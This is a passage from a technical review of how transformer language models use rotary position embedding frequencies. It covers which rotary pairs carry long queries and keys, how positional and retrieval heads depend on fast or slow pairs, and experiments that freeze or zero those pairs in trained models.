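Every angle θr in the integral lies between 0 and π, where the sine is positive, so U increases with θ up to the limit. The best allowed frequency is therefore π/W, whatever the shape of P.

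The limit determines this answer, because U can keep rising beyond it. If relevance is spread evenly from 0 to W, the score is 1 − sin x/x with x = θW, and without the limit it peaks at x ≈ 4.493, exactly the optimum in Oka and colleagues' appendix. The two accounts use nearly the same mathematics, but they differ in whether the relevant length is the training window L or the dependency width W.

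If the dependencies fill the whole window, the two accounts are very hard to tell apart in a real model. For Llama-2, π/L falls at pair 50, next to Oka and colleagues' optimum at pair 49. Jonasson's bound for offset features, 2π/L, allows any pair from 46 up. The observed mean, pair 53.5, satisfies this bound and rotates more slowly than either optimum.

Wu and colleagues therefore kept the window fixed and changed the data. They generated sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks of length B. Each block had a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number in the block was that value plus random noise. A two-layer attention-only network had to output the number 16 positions back. Over seven block lengths from 32 to 2,048, the effective frequency in the second layer fell roughly as c/B, with a fitted c of 3.02, about 4% below π.

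The fitted curve runs from 0.094 radians per token for the shortest blocks to 0.0015 for the longest, a 64-fold change at the same window length. The constant also supports the half-turn limit. In this data, the correlation between two positions falls linearly with distance and reaches zero at distance B. For that profile, U without the limit would first peak at 2π/B, twice the highest frequency the limit allows.

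Calling the block length the width of the relevant information is questionable, because the target is always 16 positions back and a network that solved the task exactly would need only that one token. Wu and colleagues predict that looking up a value a fixed number of tokens after its key involves a frequency inversely proportional to that gap. Here the gap never changes, so by the same reasoning, the frequency should be constant.

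The networks trained for only 200 steps, and they may have learned to average many tokens from the current block instead. This average estimates the block's hidden value but can't recover the noise in the target. The experiment shows that the data can shift which frequencies a network uses, even when the window is fixed. It is less clear that the property in the theorem explains the shift, because Wu and colleagues measured width by correlation in the data and not by what the task requires.

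In their experiment with text, which had no fixed target distance, they trained 12-layer language models on synthetic school mathematics problems that needed two, five or ten operations, always with a window of 2,048 tokens. Problems with more operations are longer, and mutual information measurements confirmed that their solutions depended on words further back. Models trained on the longer problems used lower frequencies across their layers. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't test the constant π.

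### Window length or text structure

The experiments with a fixed window show that window length isn't the only cause. The text could still have affected the results when Oka and colleagues and Shi and colleagues varied the window, because a longer window also changes the amount of repeated content and the mix of near and distant dependencies a model can learn from, as Wu and colleagues point out. In their measurements on natural language, mutual information between tokens falls quickly at short distances but stays above zero over long ones. Each extension of the window therefore adds new dependencies for the model to learn, and W grows with L.

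It is harder to explain with the text account why the band's period is so close to the window length L. If most dependencies in language are short, a width that covers, say, 90% of them could be far shorter than the window, and the best frequency would be higher. The width would be close to L only if it had to cover the most distant dependencies too. Wu and colleagues warn against predicting a single best frequency for language, because language mixes dependencies of many widths. Such a mixture can explain a broad preference for medium and low frequencies, but it can't by itself explain why Shi and colleagues' models used a narrow band whose period doubled when the window doubled.

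Models that learn their frequencies are another test because they aren't confined to a fixed grid. Karypis and colleagues trained LeRoPE models at four sizes with a window of 2,048 tokens, and at one size also with windows of 4,096 and 8,192. In all six models, a single pair came to dominate the effect of distance on the logit. Training slowed this pair to between a fifth and a twelfth of its starting frequency. By the end of training, it rotated by 2.71 to 3.09 radians over the window, which is closer to π than to 3.66 or 4.49.

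They also repeated part of the experiment on Python code, which lets us compare the two causes. The table shows the dominant pair's period in tokens.

| Training window | Web text | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4,243 | 5,250 |
| 8,192 | 18,098 | 16,627 |

Switching from web text to code lengthened the period by 24% at the shorter window and shortened it by 8% at the longer one. Quadrupling the window multiplied the period by 4.3 on web text and 3.2 on code. For these two kinds of text, window length affected the period far more than content did. The comparison isn't conclusive, because code and web text may both contain dependencies that extend across the whole window. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no single dominant pair, only several with much weaker effects, so the result may not fully apply to them.

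The shape of the dominant pair's contribution suggests why the whole window could matter even when most dependencies are short. The contribution starts near zero, falls to its lowest point around the middle of the window and returns to near zero at the end, like the negative half of a wave. This is roughly the shape of an offset feature. Softmax includes every token in the window, so a pair that lowers the scores of distant, irrelevant tokens has to do so at all their distances. On this view, the pair's period would depend on how many tokens the softmax includes, and not only on where the useful ones are.

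A direct test would keep the dependencies fixed and lengthen the window, for example by training on blocks of 128 tokens with windows of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The band should stay where it is if the dependency width sets its frequency, but the frequency should halve each time the window doubles if the window sets it. None of the four groups that measured band locations in their own trained models reports this experiment.

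## Whether the pattern recurs across heads, layers and models

In nearly every trained language model that researchers have examined, the longest queries and keys are in slow pairs, but the pair numbers of the bands vary with the base and with training. In the five models described above, the average ranges from pair 37 in Phi-3 Small to pair 117 in Gemma 7B, which has twice as many pairs per head. Models with similar bands can also use them in different kinds of head. It is harder to establish whether heads with the same job use the same frequencies, partly because each test detects only some kinds of head.

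### Slow pairs in other models

Barbero and colleagues repeated their Gemma 7B measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a larger base (500,000), a longer context (128,000 tokens) and groups of query heads that share keys. Slow pairs again had the longest queries and keys, and value vectors again had no pattern across the pairs. The long vectors began at about pair 40 of 64, compared with about pair 102 of 128 in Gemma. The usual formula, without the extra slowing that Llama 3.1 applies for long contexts, gives a frequency of 0.00027 for that pair in Llama and 0.00063 for the one in Gemma. Barbero and colleagues report about 0.0001 for Llama, which overstates the difference between the two models.

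Barbero and colleagues also plotted the queries of four heads in Llama's last layer that share one set of keys. One of them, a diagonal head, used the fast pairs much more than the others. Because the keys are shared, this difference must come from the queries. They report no Llama counterpart to Gemma's apostrophe head, so the replication supports their map of vector lengths and their account of fast pairs, but not their suggestion that slow pairs carry meaning.

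Wu and colleagues found the same shape when they measured energy. The spectra of Llama-2-7B and the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B were both concentrated in slow pairs and hardly changed with the kind of prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's spectrum was nearly flat. These spectra are averages over heads, though, so individual heads could change from one prompt to another without much effect on the average.

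Jonasson counts long keys in three quite different architectures. The earlier figures were for mean keys with a length of at least 9 in a pair. The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold.

| Model | Minimum length | Long keys found | Below the frequency bound | Also above the angle bound | Above it or within 0.1 radian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 6 | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Phi-1 | 12 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
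| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 180 | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12 | 352 | 100% | 74% | 97% |

Longer keys satisfy the bounds more reliably. DeepSeek's 640 long keys are only 40 distinct keys, because each shared key is counted 16 times.

These percentages measure recall, the share of long keys that fall where the bounds allow. Precision is much lower. Llama-2-7B has about 18,000 pairs below the frequency bound across all its heads, and only about 6% of them have a mean key length of 6 or more. In Phi-1 and DeepSeek, about 15% do. The bound therefore rules out long keys in most of the fast pairs, but it doesn't identify which slow pairs have them.

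Phi-1 and DeepSeek also provide evidence about what slow pairs are for. Half the coordinates in a Phi-1 head and two thirds of those in a DeepSeek head don't rotate, so a head could match content there without interference from distance. Yet the largest query and key values in Phi-1 are in slow rotary pairs. If slow pairs had long vectors mainly because a fully rotated head has nowhere better to match content, we would expect the largest values to be in the unrotated coordinates. The result is easier to explain if slow pairs lower the scores of distant tokens or maintain default attention to a sink, both of which Jonasson found in Phi-1.

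### Whether the fastest pairs make positional heads

The broadest survey of individual heads is *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2026), which uses the block-swapping test described earlier and is the conference version of that work. It covers 2,064 heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B, and reports a strong correspondence between behaviour and frequency use in all of them. However, it shows separate scores for every rotary pair in all 208 Gemma heads but in only six heads from each of the other models, so the evidence that the correspondence holds in all heads is much stronger for Gemma.

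In Gemma, moderately fast pairs typically behaved positionally. Slow pairs generally behaved symbolically, and some of the very fastest gave nearly uniform attention.

A head can favour certain positions by using moderately fast pairs, not only the fastest ones. Barbero and colleagues' search for long vectors in the fastest pairs would miss such a head.

The two studies also tested position at different scales. A previous-token head has to distinguish neighbouring tokens, which takes fast rotation. Urrutia and colleagues swapped lines from a list of 256 names and colours. Each line is about six tokens long if the name and the colour are one token each, so their nine evenly spaced lines were roughly 190 tokens apart. A head can favour one of these positions over another without distinguishing neighbouring tokens.

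The test may also make the fastest pairs look more uniform than they are, because it averages attention over each line. Pair 0 makes almost a full turn in six tokens, so averaging a cosine of that frequency over six tokens removes about 95% of its variation. Pair 0 could increase attention to particular tokens within every line and still give each line nearly the same average. This affects the finding about moderately fast pairs less, because slower rotations don't cancel within a line.

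For slow pairs, much of the result follows from the rotation speed alone. The slowest pair in Gemma 2 2B turns only about 9 degrees over a list of some 1,500 tokens, so moving a token hardly changes what the pair adds to that token's logit. Such a pair would act symbolically in almost any head, whether or not the model had learned to use it. Scores from an untrained model would help separate the effect of rotation speed from what the model learned.

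Heads are harder to classify than pairs. Positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated across Gemma's heads, as the exclusion principle suggests, but a single head can contain pairs of both kinds, as the mixed head described earlier (layer 12, head 0) does. In one of its positional pairs, the keys all point in roughly the same direction while the queries point in different directions, so the queries could select different positions for different prompts, whereas a previous-token head always attends to the same distance. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is mixed in another way, since it attends to a particular token at a particular distance.

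### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers tended to score as positional and heads in late layers as symbolic. For the four Llama and Qwen models, Urrutia and colleagues published maps of the scores by layer but no numerical trend. They report only that symbolic behaviour predominated in these models when the question was about the first name in the list. This evidence is too limited to treat the change from early to late layers as a general rule.

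The balance also depends on the question. In Gemma 2 2B too, symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first name in the list, but the balance gradually shifted away from it as the question moved to later names. The model and prompt format stayed the same, so a head's place on the map depends partly on the prompt. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' stable spectra, because the lengths of queries and keys can stay the same while the angles between them change.

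Most heads in Gemma 7B's last layer are diagonal, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the trend. The block-swapping test misses most of the attention of diagonal and previous-token heads, because that attention goes to a token outside the swapped lines. A last layer full of positional heads could therefore still look symbolic on this test.

Heads that do the same job also appear at different depths in different models. The previous-token heads that Cheng and colleagues found to depend most on fast pairs are in layer 0 of Gemma 7B, layer 14 of Llama 3 8B and layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B. Head numbers recur even less, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

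### Heads that do the same job

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compares more models, including some without RoPE. Li combined each head's query and key matrices into one matrix and calculated its eigenvalues. These are real if the matrix only stretches vectors along fixed directions, and some are complex if it also rotates them. Li's score is the total size of the imaginary parts divided by the total size of the eigenvalues.

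In each of seven models, Li took the five heads that attended most to the previous token and ranked their scores against all the other heads in that model. Their median rank was between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three RoPE models (Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B) and between the 14th and 26th in the four models without RoPE. Li attributes this difference to RoPE models having to use rotation to find the previous token, while a model with a learned vector for each position can match neighbouring position vectors, which is much like matching content.

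There are only 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so a separation this clean has a probability of 1 in 35, or 0.029, if the position scheme makes no difference. That is the lowest probability possible when comparing three models with four. Li names the small number of models as the main limitation, and two of the RoPE models belong to the same family.

A high score is also less distinctive than it may seem, because random matrices score about 0.61. Previous-token heads in the RoPE models stay near that level during training, while the typical head falls to between 0.40 and 0.45. In Pythia, this difference emerged at the same time as the previous-token behaviour, so the score can't be used early in training to predict which heads will become previous-token heads.

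Retrieval heads, which copy information from far back in the text, are less consistent. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character code in long passages from books and asked four models to repeat it. Bayram classed a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention often fell on the sentence containing the code when the model was about to answer, and compared the sizes of the query weights in these heads with those in all the others.

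| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Difference in query-weight size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 of 1,024 | +0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 of 1,024 | +0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 of 1,024 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 of 784 | −0.49 |

Retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5. Both differences remained significant when Bayram compared heads only within the same layer. The difference in Llama-2 is almost as large as OLMo-2's but did not remain significant, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between layers. The RoPE base alone can't explain the disagreement between models, because OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 have the same base but different results.

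A second method of identifying retrieval heads selected largely different heads, overlapping with the first method's selection by only 22% in Qwen2.5 and 47% in OLMo-2. The signs still stayed opposite, so the detection method is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the result comes from one researcher, four models and one artificial task, and we can't tell whether architecture, training data or something else reverses the sign.

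Bayram's result doesn't contradict the pattern for slow pairs, because the measure covers a whole head's query weights without separating them by frequency. When Bayram tested individual frequencies, retrieval depended on slow pairs in all five models. But the size of a head's query weights doesn't indicate the same function in every model. Looking for retrieval heads among those with small query weights works in Qwen2.5 but not in OLMo-2.

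### Predicting the frequencies of a new model

For most of this evidence, researchers examined a model and then explained what they found, but Li recorded some predictions in advance. An important one was that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it, would have strongly asymmetric query-key matrices. In GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE, their matrices turned out to be relatively symmetric, like those of heads that match content. This is probably because a previous-token head has already copied the information they need, so the induction head only has to match it. A head's apparent job therefore doesn't determine what its own query-key matrix does, because earlier heads may do the positional part.

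It is reasonable to predict that the longest keys in a large model trained on ordinary text will mostly be in pairs that don't complete a turn over the training length, and that a strong previous-token head will need its fast pairs, though one has to find that head by its attention first. There is much less support for predicting which slow pairs a particular head will use, or in which layer a given function will appear.

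Even the first prediction requires the right training length. Jonasson lists DeepSeek-V2-Lite's context as 163,840 tokens. At the original frequencies, set by a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would turn about three and a half times over that length. The frequency bound would then exclude every pair, which would mean predicting no offset features in a model that has many. Jonasson treats nine pairs, 23 to 31, as slow enough, which fits a length of 4,096 tokens or, equivalently, frequencies slowed fortyfold for the longer context.

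Small models trained on text give mixed results. The band was close to the predicted pair in Shi and colleagues' models, but often far from it in Oka and colleagues' models. Some small models also have few pairs to choose from. A Pythia-410m head has only eight rotary pairs, each about three times slower than the one before. Only the slowest two turn less than a full circle over its 2,048-token context, so a correct prediction there would be weaker evidence than one in a head with 64 pairs.

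In tiny models trained on a single task, the frequencies used depend more on the task than on any general pattern. In *AdaRoPE* (2026), a model with one layer and one head learned to judge whether a marked token fell within a given interval. It relied mainly on its second rotary pair and hardly used the others. In Wu and colleagues' two-layer networks, changing only the data altered the effective frequency 64-fold. These models have too few heads for an average over many jobs to produce the usual preference for slow pairs.

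A prediction for a new small language model should therefore describe averages over its heads and take into account the base, the training length and the kind of text. If the model has learned only a narrow task, the prediction should start from the distances that task requires, because the spectra of Llama or Gemma are a poor guide.

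## Removing or freezing rotations in trained models

We can't tell from long vectors in a slow pair whether a model needs the pair's content, its rotation or neither, so researchers have altered slow pairs in trained models and checked what the models could still do. Some set the pair's coordinates to zero, which removes both its content and its position signal. Others freeze the pair by stopping its rotation, which removes only the position signal.

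### One pair altered in both ways

Take a pair with frequency 0.0002 that can add at most 6 to a scaled logit. The table shows its contribution for three keys.

| Key | Distance | As trained | Zeroed | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the query (φ = 0) | 100 | 6.00 | 0 | 6 |
| Matches the query (φ = 0) | 5,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 6 |
| Points the opposite way (φ = π) | 100 | −6.00 | 0 | −6 |

As trained, the pair favours the nearby matching key over the opposite one by a factor of about 160,000, and over an identical key 5,000 tokens back by a factor of about 16. Freezing removes only the preference for the nearer key, while zeroing removes both preferences.

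Zeroing has to cover both coordinates of a pair. If only one coordinate of the query is zeroed, the other still adds an amount to the logit that changes with distance. *RACE* (2026), a method for compressing stored keys, therefore keeps or drops whole pairs.

### Stopping the slowest pairs

Oka and colleagues stopped the rotation of the slowest pairs in every head of several trained models, without retraining the models, and measured perplexity on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

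| Model | Base | All pairs rotate | Fastest 90% rotate | Fastest 75% | Fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 500,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

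Most of these differences come from how far the stopped pairs would otherwise have turned. When the slowest quarter of pairs stopped, the fastest of them would have turned 4.1 radians (more than half a turn) over the test text in Gemma and Llama-2, which use base 10,000, but only 0.22 radians in Llama 3 (base 500,000) and 0.13 in Qwen3 (base 1,000,000). When only the slowest tenth stopped, Gemma and Llama-2 lost up to about 1 radian of rotation, and perplexity rose by 7% in Gemma and 2% in Llama-2.

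Oka and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a model hardly uses the pairs that rotate more slowly than its frequency band. Qwen3 doesn't fit this explanation. Its band is at pair 51 on average, so stopping pairs 48 to 63 also stopped the band, yet perplexity didn't change. It didn't change because pair 51 turns less than 0.1 radians over the 4,096 tokens of the test text. However, Qwen3's training sequences were ten times as long. Over that length, the stopped pairs would turn by up to 1.3 radians, and stopping them might raise perplexity.

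Phi-3's result is harder to explain. At a base of 1,000,000, the slowest tenth of its pairs rotate by no more than about 1 degree over the test text, yet stopping them raised perplexity from 2.8 to 46. Stopping the slowest quarter did almost no further damage, although the additional pairs rotate several times as far. Oka and colleagues attribute the damage to Phi-3's sparse attention, in which each head can attend to only some blocks of earlier text and so has fewer ways to recover long-range information. But one degree of rotation carries very little information, so a problem with how the intervention worked on this model seems at least as likely.

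Oka and colleagues also conclude that models use these slow pairs only weakly. Freezing can't establish that, because a frozen pair still adds the dot product of its query and key components to the attention score. In the example above, the frozen pair still adds 6 when the key matches the query and −6 when the key points the opposite way. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen3 show only that these models can predict 4,096 tokens of text without the slow rotations.

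### Deletion and freezing in individual heads

Shi and colleagues compared the two interventions one pair at a time, using RFIS for deletion and RPD for freezing. They also scored each head of Qwen3-4B on retrieval by measuring the attention from a question's tokens to the passage that contains the evidence. Strong retrieval heads were rare and mostly in the middle layers.

In these heads, deleting a pair slower than the band often changed attention substantially, while freezing it usually changed attention much less. Changing pairs in the band or faster ones often had little effect. Heads with weaker retrieval scores often relied on the band and the faster pairs, and freezing these pairs had large effects in the same places as deleting them. Many heads showed both patterns. Shi and colleagues found similar heads in Llama 3.1 8B and in two middle layers of Gemma 7B.

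Freezing the slowest pairs was partly bound to have little effect, since they hardly turn even over the 32,768 tokens of the Qwen3 test. The finding that deleting them matters is more informative. Most of the evidence is visual. Shi and colleagues present the scores as heatmaps whose colours exaggerate small values, so a score one thousandth of the maximum appears a quarter of the way up the scale.

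They describe retrieval and position as a complete taxonomy of what heads do with the frequencies, but one of their measures fits it poorly. They scored how much of each head's attention goes to the latest 128 tokens, excluding the first token in the text, and found no comparably clear relation between this score and the frequencies a head depends on. This may be because a head can use either fast or slow pairs to favour recent tokens.

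### Freezing the band after training

Shi and colleagues also tested whether freezing affects what a model can do. They took one of the 380-million-parameter models described earlier, with a base of 10,000 and a training length of 2,048 tokens, and froze two neighbouring pairs at a time in every head. They tested it on commonsense reasoning and on six tasks that require finding an answer in a given text. Three of the six (FDA, SWDE and NQ) have median prompt lengths of 1,230 to 3,312 tokens before cropping to fit the model. The other three (SQuAD, TriviaQA and DROP) have medians of 169 to 337 tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

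| Frozen pairs | Periods in tokens | Commonsense | All six retrieval tasks | Three with long prompts | Three with short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.66 | 27.72 | 20.5 | 34.9 |
| 1–2 | 8–11 | 42.48 | 25.43 | 17.6 | 33.3 |
| 5–6 | 26–35 | 42.49 | 25.92 | 18.0 | 33.8 |
| 9–10 | 84–112 | 42.25 | 25.28 | 18.6 | 32.0 |
| 13–14 | 265–353 | 42.12 | 23.81 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| 17–18 | 838–1,117 | 42.45 | 23.44 | 16.3 | 30.6 |
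| 19–20 | 1,490–1,987 | 42.81 | 27.35 | 18.9 | 35.8 |
| 21–22 (the band) | 2,650–3,533 | 42.63 | 21.57 | 9.5 | 33.6 |
| 23–24 | 4,712–6,283 | 42.74 | 24.87 | 16.1 | 33.6 |
| 25–26 | 8,379–11,173 | 42.73 | 26.42 | 18.9 | 34.0 |
| 29–30 | 26,495–35,333 | 42.76 | 27.64 | 20.6 | 34.7 |

Freezing the band reduced accuracy the most, almost entirely on long prompts. Accuracy on FDA fell from 17.60% to 2.18%. Cropping can't explain the losses, because Shi and colleagues had to crop only 7% of the SWDE prompts, and accuracy on SWDE still fell by almost 12 points. On short prompts, accuracy fell most after freezing pairs 13–14, whose periods are close to the length of a typical short prompt. This suggests that the model uses rotation at several scales and the band provides the longest scale it needs.

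None of the ten interventions changed the commonsense score by more than about half a point, even when fast pairs stopped rotating, so the score's stability is weak evidence about which rotations matter.

This experiment shows that a trained model can rely on slow rotation, here in a band that turns by about 210 to 280 degrees over the training length. The tasks don't require that rotation, since a model that Shi and colleagues trained without rotation in the band or any slower pair scored slightly higher on them. Freezing the much slower pairs 29–30, which turn by less than 30 degrees over the training length, made almost no difference.

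### Zeroing slow pairs in retrieval heads

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) reasoned that fast pairs are useless for finding information at unpredictable distances, because no choice of vectors makes them contribute positively every time. They trained a single attention head to look up values by key, with the keys at random positions. With RoPE, the head learned smaller values for the fast coordinates. Removing those coordinates hardly affected its performance, while removing the slow ones greatly reduced it. Without RoPE, neither pattern appeared.

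They then zeroed coordinates in the retrieval heads of four language models. They counted a head as a retrieval head if more than half of the attention from the question and answer went to the instruction and documents, excluding the first token. In one test, the models answered questions about 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. In another, GSM8K, they solved short school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the document test, then on GSM8K.

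| Model | Unchanged | 32 fastest coordinates zeroed | 16 slowest zeroed | 32 slowest zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1, 59.7 | 53.4, 59.5 | 27.7, 0.9 | 15.2, 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7, 64.6 | 56.9, 61.6 | 46.2, 29.3 | 36.6, 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7, 81.8 | 56.5, 72.5 | 19.9, 6.1 | 0.6, 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 78.0, 83.3 | 79.1, 84.4 | 56.5, 74.8 | 50.1, 21.8 |

The heads have 128 coordinates, so 32 coordinates are 16 of the 64 pairs. In the largest model, Chiang and Yogatama also zeroed half of all the coordinates. Accuracy on the documents rose to 80.3% when they zeroed the fastest half and fell to 43.1% when they zeroed the slowest half. This difference makes it very likely that they sorted the coordinates by speed, as they state. In the half-split layout, the first and last 64 stored coordinates each contain one coordinate from every pair, so zeroing either half in stored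 order should do similar damage.

The effect also depended on distance. With the 16 slowest coordinates zeroed, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but didn't fall at all when it was in the last one, next to the question. OLMo-2-7B showed the same pattern more mildly. This pattern fits content matching, because faster pairs can still match a nearby key, but only slow pairs stay aligned over long distances. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit as well, since its accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

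Performance in mathematics collapsed when slow coordinates were zeroed, even though the problems are short, which is a reason not to treat slow pairs as specialised for long-distance retrieval. Chiang and Yogatama did not test other heads for comparison, so their results could also mean that zeroing slow coordinates in enough heads of any kind disables a model.

### Dose and controls

Bayram added that comparison, using the earlier task of repeating a code hidden in a long text. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off all 87 retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. Zeroing a few coordinates in one retrieval head at a time also had no effect, because the other heads could compensate. Bayram therefore altered the 30 strongest retrieval heads together, in texts of 4,096 tokens.

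Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in these heads lowered recall to 0.885. Zeroing the 16 fastest, 16 random ones or the 16 with the largest query weights left it at 1.00. So did zeroing the slowest coordinates in the same number of other heads from the same layers. The damage grew quickly with the number of coordinates:

| Coordinates zeroed per head | Recall, slowest zeroed | Recall, random zeroed |
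|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

The random control is gentler than it seems because it zeroes individual coordinates rather than complete pairs. On average, zeroing 32 random coordinates completely removes only about one of the 16 slowest pairs, while several others lose one coordinate and keep contributing through the other. Zeroing 16 random complete pairs would be a fairer comparison.

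The damage also depends on what share of the retrieval heads Bayram altered. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slowest eighth of the coordinates lowered recall by only 0.045 more than zeroing the fastest when Bayram altered 30% of the retrieval heads. The difference was 0.585 at half of the heads and 0.975 at all of them. Mistral 7B seemed unaffected at 31% of the heads but lost 0.69 at all of them. A test on a fixed number of heads can therefore miss the effect in a model with many retrieval heads.

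The method used to identify retrieval heads matters just as much. Bayram's main method goes by a head's strongest attention. In Mistral, zeroing the slow coordinates in half of the heads it identified seemed to matter only a little, and did less harm than zeroing them in the control heads. A stricter method measures attention from the answer tokens back to the code. Zeroing the slow coordinates in half of the heads identified this way lowered recall to zero, while doing so in the control heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing destroyed nearly all recall with either method, even though the two methods identified few of the same heads. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, which changed between runs even with the same method.

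Zeroing shows that a head needs certain pairs, but not that those pairs are enough. In *FASA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few pairs are enough by calculating scores from only those pairs in each head and checking how many of the head's top tokens the scores recovered. The best 16 of 64 pairs recovered 55% of the top 64 tokens, and the best 8 recovered 43%, compared with 2% for a random choice of tokens. A few pairs therefore account for much of the head's choice of tokens, but close to half of its top tokens depend on the other pairs. Wang and colleagues chose the pairs for their agreement with the full head, regardless of rotation speed, and left them rotating, so this result doesn't separate the effects of content and position.

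### Why freezing and zeroing give compatible results

Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. When Oka and colleagues froze the slowest 16 pairs in every head, perplexity stayed at 2.29. When Chiang and Yogatama zeroed the same pairs in only the retrieval heads of the instruction-tuned version, accuracy on the documents fell from 54% to 15%, and the model got almost no mathematics answers right. The model's performance depended on these pairs, but it predicted text just as well when they didn't rotate.

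Both can be true because these 16 pairs rotate slowly. At base 500,000, the fastest of them turns less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens, even before the extra slowing that Llama 3.1 applies. Freezing that pair changes its contribution by at most about a fifth of |q||k|, and freezing the slower pairs changes theirs much less, while zeroing a pair can remove its entire contribution.

The same calculation counts against Bayram's suggestion that zeroing the slow pairs harms retrieval because they encode long-range position. In OLMo-2, the eight slowest pairs turn less than 3 degrees over the test texts, so they can hardly distinguish one position from another. What zeroing removed must have been almost entirely independent of position. Recall in Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat lower at 8,192 tokens (0.22) than at 4,096 (0.28 to 0.34 in three runs), which Bayram takes as a sign that the dependence grows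 with distance. But the zeroed pairs barely turn even over 8,192 tokens, and a simpler explanation is that the longer text contains twice as many competing tokens.

These results make it likely that models need the slowest pairs for something other than position, but not necessarily for matching particular words. As in the experiment on massive values, the damage could also come from losing default attention. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking where the attention goes after zeroing.

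### What could still count against this reading

Perplexity may be too insensitive to show that slow rotation is dispensable. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from nearby ones, so a model can lose some retrieval ability without predicting much worse. In Bayram's first experiment on OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates made the model fail on 11.5% of the hidden codes but raised its perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%. Freezing the slow pairs of Llama 3 might do similar harm that Oka and colleagues' test would not detect. A retrieval test on the frozen model would settle this, ideally with texts long enough that the frozen pairs would otherwise have turned noticeably. If recall fell sharply even in short texts, where freezing removes almost no rotation, that would cast doubt on the content reading.

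More generally, a model never encounters zeroed coordinates in training, so later layers may fail because their input is unfamiliar, not because a particular piece of information is missing. Zeroing long, slow pairs also disturbs a head more than zeroing the same number of fast ones. Experiments that disrupt massive values have the same weakness. Bayram's comparison with the largest query weights helps, but a coordinate's query weights don't determine how much it changes attention. A better control would zero enough faster pairs to change the attention weights by the same amount, then compare recall.

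Freezing can also produce unfamiliar scores, since distant keys contribute as if they were next to the query. In *EliteKV*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) kept only the most important pairs rotating in each head of Llama-2-7B and froze the others. They chose the pairs by how well the partly frozen head reproduced its original attention scores. In most heads, the eight most important pairs mainly rotated at medium speed.

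Zhou and colleagues report that a change this large requires further training, but that a small fraction of the original training was enough to match or even exceed the original performance. Much of the immediate damage from freezing may therefore come from the sudden change rather than a permanent need for the missing rotations. Alternatively, the extra training could have moved the lost functions into the pairs that still rotated.

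## Training models with a restricted set of frequencies

Training a model from the start with some rotations missing tests whether it can learn a task without those frequencies. The model never comes to rely on the missing rotations, so its later layers don't receive the unfamiliar inputs that freezing can cause in a finished model. In models with a single rotary pair, the choice of frequency determines which tasks the model can learn. Restricting the frequencies affects language models much less, at least on texts no longer than those they trained on.

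### One head with one frequency

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* studies models with one layer, one head and one frequency, trained on sequences of 33 tokens that end in a question. In the index task, the question is a number and the answer is the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the question is a symbol and the answer is the integer attached to it, wherever the pair appears. Each model uses one of ten frequencies, from no rotation to one full turn over the sequence (0.19 radians per token). The index task needed the faster frequencies in this range, and the retrieval task needed the slower ones.

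In the index task, the trained keys all lined up in one direction, while the queries fanned out, with a different angle for each position. If the requested position is r tokens back, the query lies θr behind the keys, so the logit at distance p is

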